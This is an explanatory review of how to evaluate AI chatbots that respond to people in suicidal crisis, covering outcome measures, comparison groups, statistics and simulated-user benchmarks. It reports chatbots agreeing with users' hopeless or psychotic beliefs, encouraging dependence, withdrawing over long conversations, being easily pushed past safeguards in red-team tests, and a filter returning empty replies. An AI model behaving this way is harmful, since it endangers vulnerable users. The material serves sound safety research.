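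*Public Health Risk Management, Policy, and Ethical Imperatives* cites a study in which therapy and companion chatbots endorsed harmful suggestions in nearly a third of test scenarios about adolescents in crisis. Human responders made the same mistake in four of the monitored Hopeline calls. The results aren't directly comparable because researchers choose test scenarios to be difficult, but the mistake seems to have been very rare in ordinary hotline calls.

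Empathy ratings may even reward replies that agree with a person's harmful beliefs. Ovsyannikova and colleagues measured, among other things, how validating a reply was, and agreeing with the person counted toward that rating. That is reasonable when someone is upset about a bad day. But if someone believes that their family would be better off without them, a reply could be rated higher for agreeing, even though agreeing is dangerous.

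Users can also shape the responder, which no caller can do to a counselor. *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support* notes that general-purpose chatbots change their responses to suit users' instructions. The woman who confided in Harry had found that persona on Reddit, so a test of ChatGPT with its ordinary settings might have revealed little about how Harry would respond.

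### Fewer invitations to talk as risk increases

A model can also fail by disengaging. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, tested OLMo-2-32b, a model whose training data and code are public. They wrote statements expressing seven risk factors for suicide, including hopelessness and previous suicide attempts and self-injury, and arranged them in random order for five fictional clients. Forty-three therapists and trainees played the clients, put each statement into their own words, and recorded what each of the model's replies contained.

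Only 14% of the 829 replies invited the person to continue talking about the problem, and invitations became rarer as the conversation went on. For a message about earlier self-injury, the estimated probability of an invitation fell from about 5% on the first turn to 0.8% on the seventh (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 3.5%). A counselor should instead stay in the conversation when a person reveals more danger.

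Most of the other measures looked better. Nearly all the replies expressed empathy and encouraged the person to contact someone, and the odds that a reply acknowledged the risk rose by 62% for roughly every two turns. A participant in one of the compassion studies might have rated these replies highly. To find the problem, an evaluator has to check whether a reply leaves room for the person to say more, and check again several messages later.

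The study doesn't fully establish why the invitations became rarer. Each new message added one risk factor, so the length of the conversation and the number of risks always increased together. The model might have reacted to the accumulating risk, or it might invite people to continue less often in any long conversation. Seven-message conversations about an ordinary problem would have helped separate these explanations. The person who wrote each message also marked the reply, and no group of counselors responded to the same messages.

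Judd and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one model and five of the 5,040 possible orders of the risk factors, so the rates may not apply to other systems. They are right that, given the finding, other developers must still look for the same fault. A test of single messages would miss it.

### One fault repeated for every user

A poor counselor affects only the people who reach that counselor, while a fault in a language model affects every user who triggers it. The model's failures are therefore correlated, affecting the same kinds of people for the same reason.

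Two services with the same average failure rate can therefore carry different risks. Suppose a hotline and a chatbot each serve a million people, everyone tries twice, and 1% of people get a harmful reply on each try. If the hotline's failures depend only on which counselor answers, about 100 people will get a harmful reply both times. If the chatbot always fails with the same kind of user, such as those who describe their intentions indirectly, 10,000 will. The real difference is smaller, because counselors at one center share training and blind spots, and a chatbot's replies vary somewhat.

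A person who gets a bad answer from one company's chatbot may get much the same from another's if the models share a weakness. RAND's *AI Models Are Skilled at Identifying Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (2025) reports that all three models tested tended to overrate how appropriate clinicians' replies to suicidal people were. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) audited five models on 2,046 messages and found that several were consistent and generally reliable when users stated a crisis explicitly, but that harmful or inappropriate replies were concentrated in the self-harm and suicidal thoughts categories.

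Correlation also changes what a study can show. The reports on imminent-risk calls came from 132 responders, so no single responder could determine the result. A trial of one chatbot has a single responder, whether it enrolls 100 users or 10,000. The average result could look good while a small group of users consistently does badly, and any group missing from the trial will still be untested when the service opens to everyone.

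The same property makes faults easier to correct. A hotline that discovers a common mistake has to retrain hundreds of people, some of whom will forget, whereas a developer can correct a model for all users at once, if the change works and doesn't introduce another fault.

### What developers can reuse

Hotline research is still useful for designing tests, even where its results don't transfer. The RAND test used an existing assessment of whether people can recognize appropriate replies to statements by someone with suicidal thoughts. Teachers, psychology students and mental health professionals had taken it in earlier studies, so the researchers had human scores for comparison. ChatGPT and Claude performed about as well as counselors, nurses and psychiatrists. This is evidence that the models can recognize a good reply, but they may not write one in the middle of a long conversation.

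Clinical risk scales also work on written conversations. In *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings*, four experts and a language model each scored 100 transcripts from the German youth service krisenchat on a 16-item scale designed for nurses. Developers could use such a scale to check whether their system detects danger, separately from whether it responds well.

The risk questions that 988 requires carry over almost word for word, since a chatbot can ask about recent suicidal thoughts as easily as a person can. The steps that follow the answer need redesigning, because a counselor who hears that an attempt is under way can call for help, but a chatbot must connect the user to a person who can.

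Silent monitoring of hotline calls gives developers a list of failures to look for, such as never asking about suicide, showing no empathy, or missing an emergency. They will need to add failures that hotlines had little reason to record, including agreement with hopeless conclusions, withdrawal over several turns, and growing dependence.

Some measures that are informative about human counselors will not be informative about a model. Empathy was informative in hotline studies because some counselors showed it and others didn't. Nearly every reply from OLMo-2-32b expressed empathy, so measuring it could hardly distinguish the model's good replies from its bad ones. Empathy was also associated with better outcomes when the responders were people, but that association may not hold for AI. A counselor's warmth may be a sign of close attention to the caller, whereas a model can produce warm sentences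 while misunderstanding the person's problem.

Human baselines also depend on what a service requires of its staff. In *Depression stigma and management of suicidal callers*, 26% of counselors at a German telephone service said that they never asked specific questions about suicide risk, or did so only if the caller brought it up. Their service didn't require them to ask. A developer that reports its system asks about suicide risk more often than human counselors should say which counselors it was compared with and whether they were required to ask.

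## Choosing outcomes and a comparison group

Before picking a questionnaire, a developer has to turn a slogan such as "supports people in crisis" into a claim that a study could prove wrong. The developer then has to choose which users to study, what to measure, when to measure it, and whom to compare the users with, ideally in that order. A developer who starts with the data already available, such as message counts, will probably end up with a claim that fits the data rather than one that matters to users.

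### Four claims and the evidence for each

A developer might claim that a system detects risk, eases distress, gets people into care, or prevents suicide attempts. Evidence for one of these claims may not support another at all.

To test whether a system detects risk, researchers need an independent assessment of the same users' risk, such as an interview by a trained clinician. They can then count the at-risk people the system missed and the people it wrongly flagged. They don't need a comparison group, because they aren't testing whether the system leaves users better off.

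The claim should be about present danger rather than future deaths, which nobody can predict well. In *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale Screen Version*, Bjureberg, Dahlin and colleagues (2022) followed 18,684 patients at Stockholm's psychiatric emergency department, where staff used a short form of the Columbia scale, a structured interview about suicidal thoughts and behavior. Thirteen patients died by suicide within a week. Seven of them were among the 3,776 who had scored at or above the best cut-off, which is about one death for every 540 high scorers. The other six had scored lower or had no score. Even a test that caught 95% of the people who died (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 95% of everyone else (its specificity) would be right about only 1.3% of the people it flagged in this group.

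Detecting that someone is in danger doesn't by itself reduce the danger. Among the high scorers in Stockholm, 24 of the 1,928 admitted to the hospital died by suicide within a year, compared with 13 of the 1,848 who weren't admitted. Doctors presumably admitted the patients who worried them most, and the difference could be due to chance, so we can't tell from these numbers whether admission helped or harmed patients.

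To show that a chat eases distress, a study needs users' own ratings from before and after, and a comparison group. If the claim is that the chat connects people with care, the study needs evidence that they reached someone. Intentions and clicks are easier to collect, but they can give conflicting results. In the Dutch trial of a short text encouraging people to contact the 113 helpline, Spahn and colleagues report that 33.1% of those who saw the text used the link to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of the control group. Yet those who saw it rated themselves more likely to contact the helpline later. Whether the text worked therefore depends on which measure is used, and neither shows how many people spoke to a counselor.

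The claim that a service prevents suicide attempts is the hardest to test. Janssen and colleagues calculated that they needed 482 users of the 113 chat service to detect a small difference in ratings. Suppose instead that 7.6% of users attempt suicide within a year, as in one group of the caring-letters trial, and that a service prevents a quarter of those attempts. A trial would need about 2,700 people in each group, all followed for the full year, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A simulation can't replace such a trial, because its projections depend on the effect that the modelers assume. Hoffberg and colleagues describe one in which Pil and colleagues modeled ten years of Flemish helpline use and projected that it could avoid 36% of future attempts.

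A single study can also find improvement on some outcomes but not others. *RAND's Silent Monitoring Protocol for Assessing Suicide Crisis Line Call Content* (Jaycox, Ramchand and colleagues) summarizes a controlled study from 1976 in which a crisis center called people every week for an average of 18 months. These people became less depressed than the control group and made better use of professional help, but the groups did not differ in suicides or suicide risk. Naming the main outcome before the study begins prevents a developer with results like these from advertising the depression finding and leaving out the rest.

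### Which users

The right outcome depends on who the users are. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) surveyed 202 people who used AI for emotional support. About half had thought about suicide or wished to be dead in the past year. But 71.3% were in therapy or taking psychiatric medication, and only 15.3% had no professional care that year. Nearly all had received a psychiatric diagnosis at some point, so they are not typical of everyone who confides in a chatbot.

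In a group like this, few people could start care for the first time. If a system raised the share starting care from 10% to 20% among the 15.3% without any, the figure for all users would rise by only 1.5 percentage points. Researchers should therefore analyze people without care separately. For those already in therapy, a better outcome might be whether they kept their appointments or told their therapist about their suicidal thoughts.

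A result also applies only to the kinds of users studied. Janssen and colleagues included only chats of at least 20 minutes. The helpline referred visitors to emergency services if they were seriously injured or if staff could not make the situation safe enough for a chat. A developer who used the same rules could make a claim about people who are safe enough to chat and stay for at least 20 minutes, but not about everyone who opens the chat window.

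### What each instrument can miss

The quickest instrument is a single question. *Remote crisis intervention and suicide risk management in COVID-19 frontline healthcare workers* describes a helpline that asked people to rate their current distress from 0 to 10 at the start and end of the contact. Because the question is about current distress, the answer can change within one conversation. But the rating doesn't distinguish fear from hopelessness, and it can fall without the person becoming safer. Janssen and colleagues instead used nine one-line items, which covered feelings including the urge to die, feeling trapped and the desire to live. They took most of the items from studies designed to track people's states over very short periods.

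The Suicidal Ideation Attributes Scale (SIDAS) has five questions, each scored from 0 to 10. They cover how often a person has had suicidal thoughts, how much control they had over them, how close they came to an attempt, how tormented they felt and how much the thoughts disrupted daily life. According to Australian National University's *Suicidal Ideation Attributes Scale (SIDAS)*, a total of 21 or more out of 50 may indicate high risk. In the survey that tested the scale, 95.8% of people without a suicide plan in the past year scored below this cut-off, but only 39.6% of those with a plan reached it. Anyone who answers "never" to the first question skips the others and scores zero, so someone who gives that answer falsely is recorded as having no suicidal thoughts.

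All five SIDAS questions cover the past month, so a person who completed the scale before and after a one-hour chat should give nearly the same answers, however much the chat helped. Even a week later, about three quarters of the month covered would fall before the chat. The scale is better suited to describing users at enrollment and following them up after a month or more.

The Columbia scale has the same problem in the form used in Stockholm, which covers suicidal thoughts in the past month and suicidal behavior in the past three months. But *Screening and Assessment for Psychological Distress among Burn Survivors* lists another version that covers only the time since the last visit, which would separate thoughts and behavior after a chat from those before it. The paper also reports that the interview typically takes about five minutes and that some researchers question whether the scale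 is a gold standard.

Although the interview is brief, about a fifth of the Stockholm patients had incomplete ratings. These patients were more often men and more often had a substance use or psychotic disorder. Bjureberg and colleagues estimate that the best cut-off caught 56.5% of suicides within a week, with a 95% confidence interval of 53.7% to 59.2%. An interval that narrow is not credible with 13 deaths, because catching seven of them is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 25% to 81%.

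With the Crisis Call Outcome Rating Scale, trained raters judge from a call or transcript how the user responded. Users don't have to answer any questions, but the score reflects the rater's impression, and an average score can hide a split between satisfied and dissatisfied chats. Mokkenstorm and colleagues used the scale in their 2017 study of 526 chats with 113 Online. Hoffberg and colleagues report that the average score was 114.1, with chats ranging from 61 to 150. Raters judged 28.7% of chats satisfied and 27.6% dissatisfied.

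The length of an exchange may also affect its score. Spahn and colleagues describe a Canadian study of a text helpline in which exchanges with more words were rated more positively on some items of this scale. Longer exchanges may help people more, or they may give raters more to praise. Language models can easily produce long replies, so a comparison with human counselors should account for word count.

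Process measures can credit a system for something it didn't do. Under the RAND protocol that Jaycox and colleagues describe, raters mark a risk factor such as suicidal intent as assessed if it came up at all, even if the caller raised it. A chatbot that never asked could therefore score well with talkative users. For direct questions about suicide, the protocol separately records whether the responder asked or the caller volunteered the information, and an evaluation of AI should record this for every item it rates. *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework* (2026) scores the crisis features of six commercial AI products, and such scores are also process measures.

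Records of care don't depend on anyone's memory or cooperation, but they miss help from friends, support groups and clinics outside the record system. They can also make a bad result look like a good one. For example, if police take someone to an emergency department against their will, the record shows that the person reached care.

### Harms to measure

A service can help most of its users and harm others, so an evaluation should report the share who became more distressed as well as the average change. It should report the same share for the comparison group, since some people in crisis get worse whether or not they use the service.

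Some scales leave little room to record worsening. Visitors to the 113 chat began with average scores of about 6.3 out of 7 for hopelessness and for feeling trapped. Anyone who started at 7 could feel much worse afterward and still score 7. Asking people directly whether they feel better, the same or worse would identify some of these cases.

Delayed help-seeking is harder to detect. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* counted an AI's behavior as "harm-facilitating" if users reported that it had encouraged or normalized something harmful, reinforced an ungrounded belief, or discouraged them from talking to other people or professionals. Users can report open discouragement, but a chatbot could also delay help by being pleasant enough that they put off calling anyone. The most direct measure of this delay is the number of days until a user talks to a friend, counselor or clinician about the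 problem, compared between groups.

Preferences may change before behavior does. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that AI support shifted people's preferences even when they had not chosen it. At the start of a four-week trial with 981 participants, its researchers asked people whether they would rather turn to an AI or a human in various situations, or had no preference. Repeating the question at the end takes little effort, though a stated preference for AI is not the same as avoiding people.

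To detect dependence, researchers need to follow users for weeks and ask whether they have tried and failed to cut down, whether they feel worse when the service is unavailable, and whether they now see less of other people. Frequent use is a weaker sign. In the survey of 202 users, 19% had used AI for emotional support very often in the past year, but someone who writes every night through a terrible month and then stops may have used the service as intended.

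Unwanted rescue matters for any system that can alert staff or emergency services. In *Exploring the lived experience of receiving mental health crisis care*, one person said officers beat and handcuffed them without asking any questions, which left them "very, very frightened". The same person said two other officers treated them kindly. Most participants had positive experiences with ambulance crews.

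Consent can be a problem even before anyone sends help. *Assessing and Responding to Suicide Risk in Children and Young People* found that helplines needed at least a name and location to act on imminent risk, and that two services recorded these details without users' explicit consent. An AI service that records such details should track how often it uses them, whether the person had agreed, and whether responders found an emergency, and should later ask the person whether they would seek help again. In Stockholm, sending help to every high scorer would have required 3,776 interventions to reach seven of the 13 people who died that week.

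### When to measure

A rating at the end of the chat is the easiest outcome to collect but the least informative about whether relief lasts. In the Lifeline's follow-up interviews, about four in ten suicidal callers reported having suicidal thoughts again within weeks. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) used a stricter test for a single chatbot session. Its main outcome, named in advance, was distress seven days later. The researchers later added a one-month questionnaire and treated its results as exploratory.

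A week is a reasonable follow-up period for a claim about distress. An immediate rating is also useful for identifying people who leave the chat worse off. Follow-up may need to last a month or more to show whether people get an appointment, and longer still to measure suicide attempts. But a study can lose most of its participants within a week. Hoffberg and colleagues note that the one-week results of the Quebec study covered 8.7% of the original sample.

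### Bounds for missing data

Missing outcome data can matter more than the outcomes recorded. In the 113 Online chat study, users' ambivalence about suicide improved in 18 of 526 chats, stayed the same in 156 and worsened in 15. The other 337 chats had no data on ambivalence.

Among the 189 chats with data, 9.5% improved. To apply that figure to all 526, one has to assume that the missing chats resembled the others. Without that assumption, the true share lies between two extremes:

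- If none of the missing chats improved, the share is 18 ÷ 526, or 3.4%.
- If all of them improved, the share is (18 + 337) ÷ 526, or 67.5%.

The share that worsened could likewise be anywhere from 2.9% to 66.9%. Neither extreme is likely, but the data don't rule out either that the chats helped most users or that they harmed most of them.

The distance between the bounds always equals the share of missing data, here 64.1 percentage points. A developer who wants bounds no more than 10 points apart, without making assumptions about the missing data, therefore needs to plan for outcomes from at least 90% of users. When a study compares two groups, the distances add up. If 20% of each group doesn't answer, the bounds on the difference between the groups are 40 points apart.

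### Improvement without any help

Complete data still wouldn't show what caused a change. Suppose that a woman's distress is usually 5 out of 10 and that she contacts a service when it reaches 9. Suppose also that the correlation between her distress now and at follow-up is 0.5. With a correlation of 1, she would be expected to stay as far above her usual level as she is now, and with 0 she would be expected to return to it completely. If her scores vary equally at both times, her expected score at follow-up without any help is

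5 + 0.5 × (9 − 5) = 7.

This is regression to the mean, and a before-after study would credit the service with those 2 points.

Suppose users' distress averages 9 when they contact the service, and similar people who get no help average 7 at follow-up. If users average 6 at follow-up, the service has lowered their distress by 1 point, not 3. If they average 7.5, they feel 1.5 points better than when they made contact, but the service has left them half a point worse off than no help would have.

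The size of the error depends on the time between measurements. The correlation between the two scores might be 0.9 over a few minutes and 0.2 over several weeks, which would give expected follow-up scores of 8.6 and 5.8. A before-after study with a longer follow-up can therefore show a larger improvement even if the service does nothing.

Researchers can't just subtract the expected drop, because nobody knows the right correlation for people in crisis, so they need a comparison group that started out in the same state. Spahn and colleagues describe a trial by Frey and colleagues in which 421 people received a screening for depression and suicide risk and information about support services. Some were also directed to a website for men with depression or suicidal thoughts. Suicidal thoughts decreased in both groups, with no significant difference between them. A before-after study of the website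 alone would have made it look effective.

### Four comparison groups

Each possible comparison group answers a different question, and each is ethical only under certain conditions.

| Comparison group | Question it answers | When it is ethical |
|---|---|---|
| Human hotline | Do users do at least as well as they would with a counselor? | Users assigned to the AI can reach a counselor at any point |
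| Referral message alone | Does the conversation add anything to telling people where to get help? | People would otherwise get no more than this, and staff step in if someone is in immediate danger |
| Ordinary chatbot | Does the special design add anything to a general-purpose model? | The ordinary chatbot has passed the same safety tests |
| Delayed start | Do users do better with the service than while waiting for it? | The wait is short, nobody in it is in acute danger, and other help stays open |

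A hotline is the obvious comparison if an AI system would replace counselors or answer people in the queue. The developer would usually aim to show that the AI is no worse than the hotline, and so must decide beforehand how much worse would be acceptable. Equal results wouldn't prove that either service helped. If distress fell from 9 to 7 in both groups, it might have fallen just as much with no service at all. A hotline is also the wrong comparison for people who would never call one.

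The maker of a general-purpose chatbot can have it continue the conversation or just tell the user whom to contact, so comparing chat with a referral message comes closest to the maker's actual choice. But a user who chats for half an hour also gets attention and distraction, and may expect to feel better. *Digital Mental Health Research Priorities* argues that comparison groups should match these general effects, and describes research in which collections of popular online content did almost as well as purpose-built digital programs. *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials* warns that trials often compare a highly engaging chatbot with minimal educational material. This mismatch is acceptable for a claim that the service as a whole is better than a phone number, but not for a claim about a particular therapeutic technique.

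To test a technique, developers should change as little else as possible between groups. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* compared a generative AI version of the Woebot chatbot with a rule-based version. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* gave its control group a digital workbook with the same lessons as the AI program.

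An ordinary chatbot is a demanding comparison for a purpose-built system. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* compared a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT and no intervention over three weeks, and depressive symptoms fell more in both chatbot groups than in the no-intervention group. The no-intervention group made it possible to tell whether either chatbot helped. If the study had left out ChatGPT, the developer might have credited the improvement to the therapy design.

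An effect size means little without its comparison group. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, a review of trials, found that chatbots reduced depressive symptoms by 0.53 standard deviations relative to a book (five studies) and 0.19 relative to a waiting list (three studies), with no significant difference from conventional care (two studies). Reading a book is unlikely to be worse than waiting. With so few studies in each comparison, other differences between them probably explain why the effect was larger against a book.

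A delayed-start trial compares the service with whatever people do while they wait. Spahn and colleagues describe a Dutch trial of a six-module online self-help program for people with suicidal thoughts, in which these thoughts fell slightly more than in a waiting-list group. It is easier to justify making people wait for a self-help course than for a reply they need tonight. The ASIST trial avoided this problem by delaying the counselors' training, so every caller still reached a counselor.

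If the comparison group is promised access in two weeks, some people in it may put off calling a clinic, which would make the service look better than it is. The comparison also ends once that group gets access, so it can't show whether the service prevents suicide attempts over a year. Researchers should measure both groups the same number of days after they asked for help. If they start counting when each person gets access, the waiting group will have had two extra weeks to recover.

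## Testing an AI responder on simulated conversations

A trial exposes people in distress to a system that may harm some of them, so a developer should first test the system on simulated users in distress, whose messages are scripted or generated by a model. If the system fails at this stage, nobody is hurt, and the developer can change it and repeat the test.

Clinicians write scenarios and the criteria that a good reply should meet. The system replies to each scenario, and an LLM judge (a separate language model) marks the replies against those criteria. Clinicians then independently mark a sample of the replies to find out how far they can trust the judge. Developers use a judge because of the number of decisions involved. Testing 25 models on *DistressBench* meant deciding more than half a million times whether a reply met a criterion.

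Developers also have to choose how to simulate the user. A fixed script sends every system the same messages, which makes systems easy to compare, but it can't adapt to their replies. A language model playing a character can react to each reply, but may not behave like a person in crisis. Human role-players, such as the therapists in the study by Judd and colleagues, may be more convincing but are much slower.

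### Fixed scripts and weighted criteria

Scale AI published *DistressBench* in October 2026. Licensed clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations in 23 categories, ranging from loneliness to the aftermath of a suicide attempt. The user sends one message in 299 of the conversations and three in nearly all the others. The AI being tested answers every message, but the judges grade only its final reply.

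Each conversation has its own list of 6 to 20 criteria, making 6,901 in total. A language model drafted most of the lists from the clinicians' notes. The clinicians then reworded 88.5% of the drafted criteria and added 1,731 of their own. They also gave each criterion a weight from 1 to 20 for its importance in that conversation. The score for a reply is

total weight of the criteria it met ÷ total weight of all the criteria.

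Suppose a list has four criteria: naming a crisis line (weight 18), acknowledging the user's pain without agreeing that things are hopeless (12), suggesting a step that could lower distress now (10), and stating that the system is not a clinician (5). A reply that meets only the first two criteria scores 67% (30 ÷ 45). A reply that meets every criterion except naming a crisis line scores 60% (27 ÷ 45), so a system can get a respectable score while omitting the most important item.

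Scale AI ran each of the 25 models three times on every conversation and averaged the scores. The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4%, the median model 71.4% and the weakest 41.2%. These scores are mostly partial credit. The best model met every criterion in 40.4% of conversations, and the median across models was 2.3%.

| What the criteria cover | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
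| Avoiding shaming or condescension | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoiding harmful suggestions | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Showing empathy | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognizing the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Giving usable crisis resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Offering steps to reduce distress | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Stating the system's limits | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The models are good at avoiding bad replies but much worse at including what the clinicians wanted. The last row matters less than it seems, because the drafting model was told to put a disclaimer criterion in every list. Removing those criteria raises scores by at most four points and doesn't change the ranking.

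A test that counted only harmful replies would have scored nearly all these models highly. It might even have given credit for empty replies. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, returned an empty final reply in 7.5% of attempts, apparently because of a filter somewhere between the model and the user. The filter blocked 34.2% of attempts in which the user was becoming more agitated, but only 0.8% of those about planning suicide.

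### Recognizing a crisis without completing the response

Across all models and runs, a model met every criterion for recognizing the crisis in 36,337 conversations. In 35.3% of these, the final reply missed at least one action that the clinicians had specified for getting the person help, such as naming a particular crisis service. Even the best model missed at least one action in 15.9% of the conversations where it recognized the crisis.

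Of 200 randomly chosen conversations with a missing action, 94.5% still included some route to human help, so the 35.3% figure does not mean that a third of these users got no help. The researchers found no route in 5.5% (95% confidence interval 3.1% to 9.6%) and no route adequate for the risk in 8.0%. In about a fifth of the longer conversations they examined, the model had mentioned a route earlier but left it out of the final reply. Scoring only the final reply counts these conversations as failures, though the user had already seen the information.

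Models offered no route to human help in about 2% of the conversations they recognized, assuming that every conversation without a missing action offered one. This figure excludes missed crises, which are conversations that contain real risk and in which the system neither recognizes the risk nor offers a route to human help. Any missed crises would be among the roughly 17,000 other scored conversations, in which a model failed at least one criterion for recognition. A developer using this test should count how many of those conversations offered no route.

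The models often omitted things they could have included. The researchers showed models their own replies beside replies that met a criterion they had failed. For failed criteria making up 85% of the lost weight, the model could identify the reply that met the criterion when told what the criterion was, but did not choose that reply as the better message. Clearer instructions might therefore recover some of the missing content, but probably not all of it, because even when a model had correctly named what its reply lacked, asking it to write a new one corrected the fault only 53.2% of the time.

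Longer replies to the same conversation tended to score higher, which complicates the ranking. Muse Spark 1.2 wrote a median of 747 words, compared with 320 across the models, and adjusting for length moves it from first place to seventh. That adjustment may be too severe, because a safety plan takes more words than an expression of sympathy. The score also doesn't measure whether someone in crisis would read such a long reply.

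### The clinician ceiling and the long conversations

The 98.7% score for the clinicians' reference replies shows that replies can meet the criteria. It does not estimate how human counselors would perform, because the clinicians, unlike the models, could see the criteria when they prepared their replies. For 659 of the 718 conversations, a language model drafted the reply from the finished criteria and a clinician then edited it.

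The judges do not appear to have favored the drafting model's style, although that model and one of the three judges came from Google. References that clinicians wrote from scratch scored slightly higher (99.5%) than the edited drafts (98.6%). A fair human baseline would require counselors to answer the same messages without seeing the criteria, preferably at the speed of a real shift.

Three messages are also too few to test how a system behaves in a long conversation. Scale AI therefore added 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which people tried to draw one Google model into unsafe behavior and succeeded in 18. The most common fault, in 15 conversations, was agreeing with the user instead of responding to the crisis. The model encouraged emotional dependence in ten conversations and reinforced psychotic beliefs in ten. Some conversations showed several faults.

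The 18 failures are a good reason not to treat a pass on three-message conversations as evidence about forty-message ones. They do not imply a 90% failure rate for ordinary users, who are not trying to defeat the system. The conversations also cover only one model and five of the 23 categories, and the labels apply to whole conversations, so they can't show when the model began to go wrong.

### Simulated users who react

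VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health) uses a language model to play the user. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 characters who differ in age, circumstances and openness. Thirty are at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at no risk. The recommended test runs two conversations of up to 30 turns with each character and costs about $220 per system.

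Early versions of the simulated users didn't resemble people, because they wrote several polished paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. After the developers told them to write in their character's style and to leave if the chatbot had nothing more to offer, many ended the conversation in apparent frustration.

The judge answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no, about whether the chatbot:

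- detected possible risk
- confirmed it by asking
- guided the user to human care
- was supportive
- kept to the limits of an AI system

The questions in each area begin with the most serious faults, and the first fault found decides the rating for that area. A reply that would lose a few points under the weighted scoring of *DistressBench* can therefore get the worst rating here. This suits a safety test better, because kind words can't make up for leaving out a crisis line. But a disagreement over one question can move a rating from best to worst.

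In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), Bentley, Belli and colleagues had clinicians rate 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, taken from an earlier version with ten characters. The clinicians gave the worst rating, "high potential for harm", 23.9% of the time. The most common reason was that the chatbot never checked whether the user was suicidal or currently unsafe, which accounted for 53.3% of the ratings for confirming risk. The Hopeline monitors had found much the same omission among human responders, though with a different mix of users.

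The clinicians thought the characters were mostly realistic as people with mental health problems (median 4 out of 5) but less realistic in how they wrote (3 out of 5). The clinicians' ratings of how openly a character spoke matched the developers' instructions only 36.5% of the time. A developer who wants to test a system on guarded users should therefore check that the simulated users were actually guarded. None of the ten characters was under 18.

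The fixed characters and public code also make VERA-MH easy to game. A developer can adjust a system until it does well with these 100 characters, or publish only the best of several runs. Both would be harder if an independent tester ran the evaluation with a private set of characters.

### Calibrating the judge

An LLM judge can be consistent but too lenient. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reports an early check in which the judge rated the chatbots' behavior as best practice 88% of the time, while clinicians gave that rating 46% of the time.

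The VERA-MH team then broke the criteria into a sequence of narrow questions. In the later study, the judge gave the top rating 27.8% of the time and the clinicians 30.7%. The large bias was gone, though the new questions may not explain the whole improvement because the two checks used different conversations.

Researchers usually report agreement between raters with a statistic that corrects for chance, such as Cohen's kappa. For *DistressBench*, three clinicians marked replies to 75 of the conversations, and any two of them gave the same verdict 83.4% of the time. Raters who marked at random, but said "met" as often as these clinicians did, would have agreed about 54% of the time. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance that the raters covered:

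(83.4 − 54) ÷ (100 − 54) = 0.64.

The majority vote of the three language models used as judges had an average kappa of 0.732 with the individual clinicians, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. A majority vote cancels out some of the random errors that a single rater makes, and the clinicians were compared one at a time, so this result doesn't mean that the judges were more expert than the clinicians.

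Scale AI also chose this panel from 455 possible panels because it agreed best with clinicians, which would slightly inflate the measured agreement. When the researchers repeated the selection with some conversations held back, agreement on those conversations was only about 0.01 lower.

A second panel, with no judge in common with the first, ranked the 25 models almost identically but gave the median model 66.6% instead of 71.4%. If a regulator set the pass mark at 70%, that model would pass with the first panel and fail with the second. Comparing systems is therefore safer than using an absolute pass mark, unless everyone has to use the same judges.

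A judge can also agree well with clinicians overall but still misrate the replies that matter most. In the VERA-MH study, agreement with the clinicians' majority rating was 0.81 on a scale similar to kappa. But in the 106 cases where that majority found a high potential for harm, the four judges tested gave the same rating only 77% to 85% of the time. Clinicians should therefore read a random sample of the replies that the judge passes, as well as those it flags.

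The clinicians' ratings are an imperfect standard. When clinicians in the VERA-MH study disagreed, the most common split was between the best and worst ratings. All six worked for Spring Health, the mental health company that developed the test and employs the researchers, and they had trained together on the criteria, so outside clinicians might agree with each other less.

Agreement on individual criteria also doesn't show that the total score measures how good a reply is. Clinicians marked the *DistressBench* sample and said whether they would send each reply. Replies they would send met 66.5% of the criteria on average, compared with 58.2% for those they wouldn't. The difference is in the expected direction but small, and the clinicians hardly agreed at all on which replies to send (a kappa of about 0.05).

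### Faults that many tests find

*Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm* (Kelly, Franz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 29 papers found in a search that ended in December 2025. Twenty of them only audited how chatbots respond when users disclose risk. Chatbots generally did well on empathy and support, and they gave few overtly harmful replies unless someone tried to get around their safeguards, which was easy to do. Leading commercial models such as ChatGPT and Claude responded better than open-source models and many companion apps.

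The replies were often generic. The chatbots didn't ask about risk unprompted, often took several turns to suggest human help, and did worst when the risk was moderate or the user only hinted at it. None suggested making the user's surroundings safer, a standard part of a counselor's safety plan, without being prompted.

Some of the models in these papers are now old, so the review can't show how a current system will perform. Its findings are more useful as a list of what to test. Failure to ask about risk, for example, also dominated the VERA-MH ratings, but a developer who used only *DistressBench* could miss it because that test has no separate category for asking.

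### Test scores and 20,000 real conversations

A simulated test is useful for a release decision only if its results help predict how the AI will behave with real users. The best evidence on this comes from a study of Ash, a purpose-built chatbot made by Slingshot AI. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) tested Ash on four published sets of prompts and then examined 20,000 conversations with users who had agreed to research. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI.

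Ash has two safeguards. The model that writes the replies can recognize risk and give crisis resources. A separate classifier checks the user's messages, and if it confirms a risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources regardless of what the model writes.

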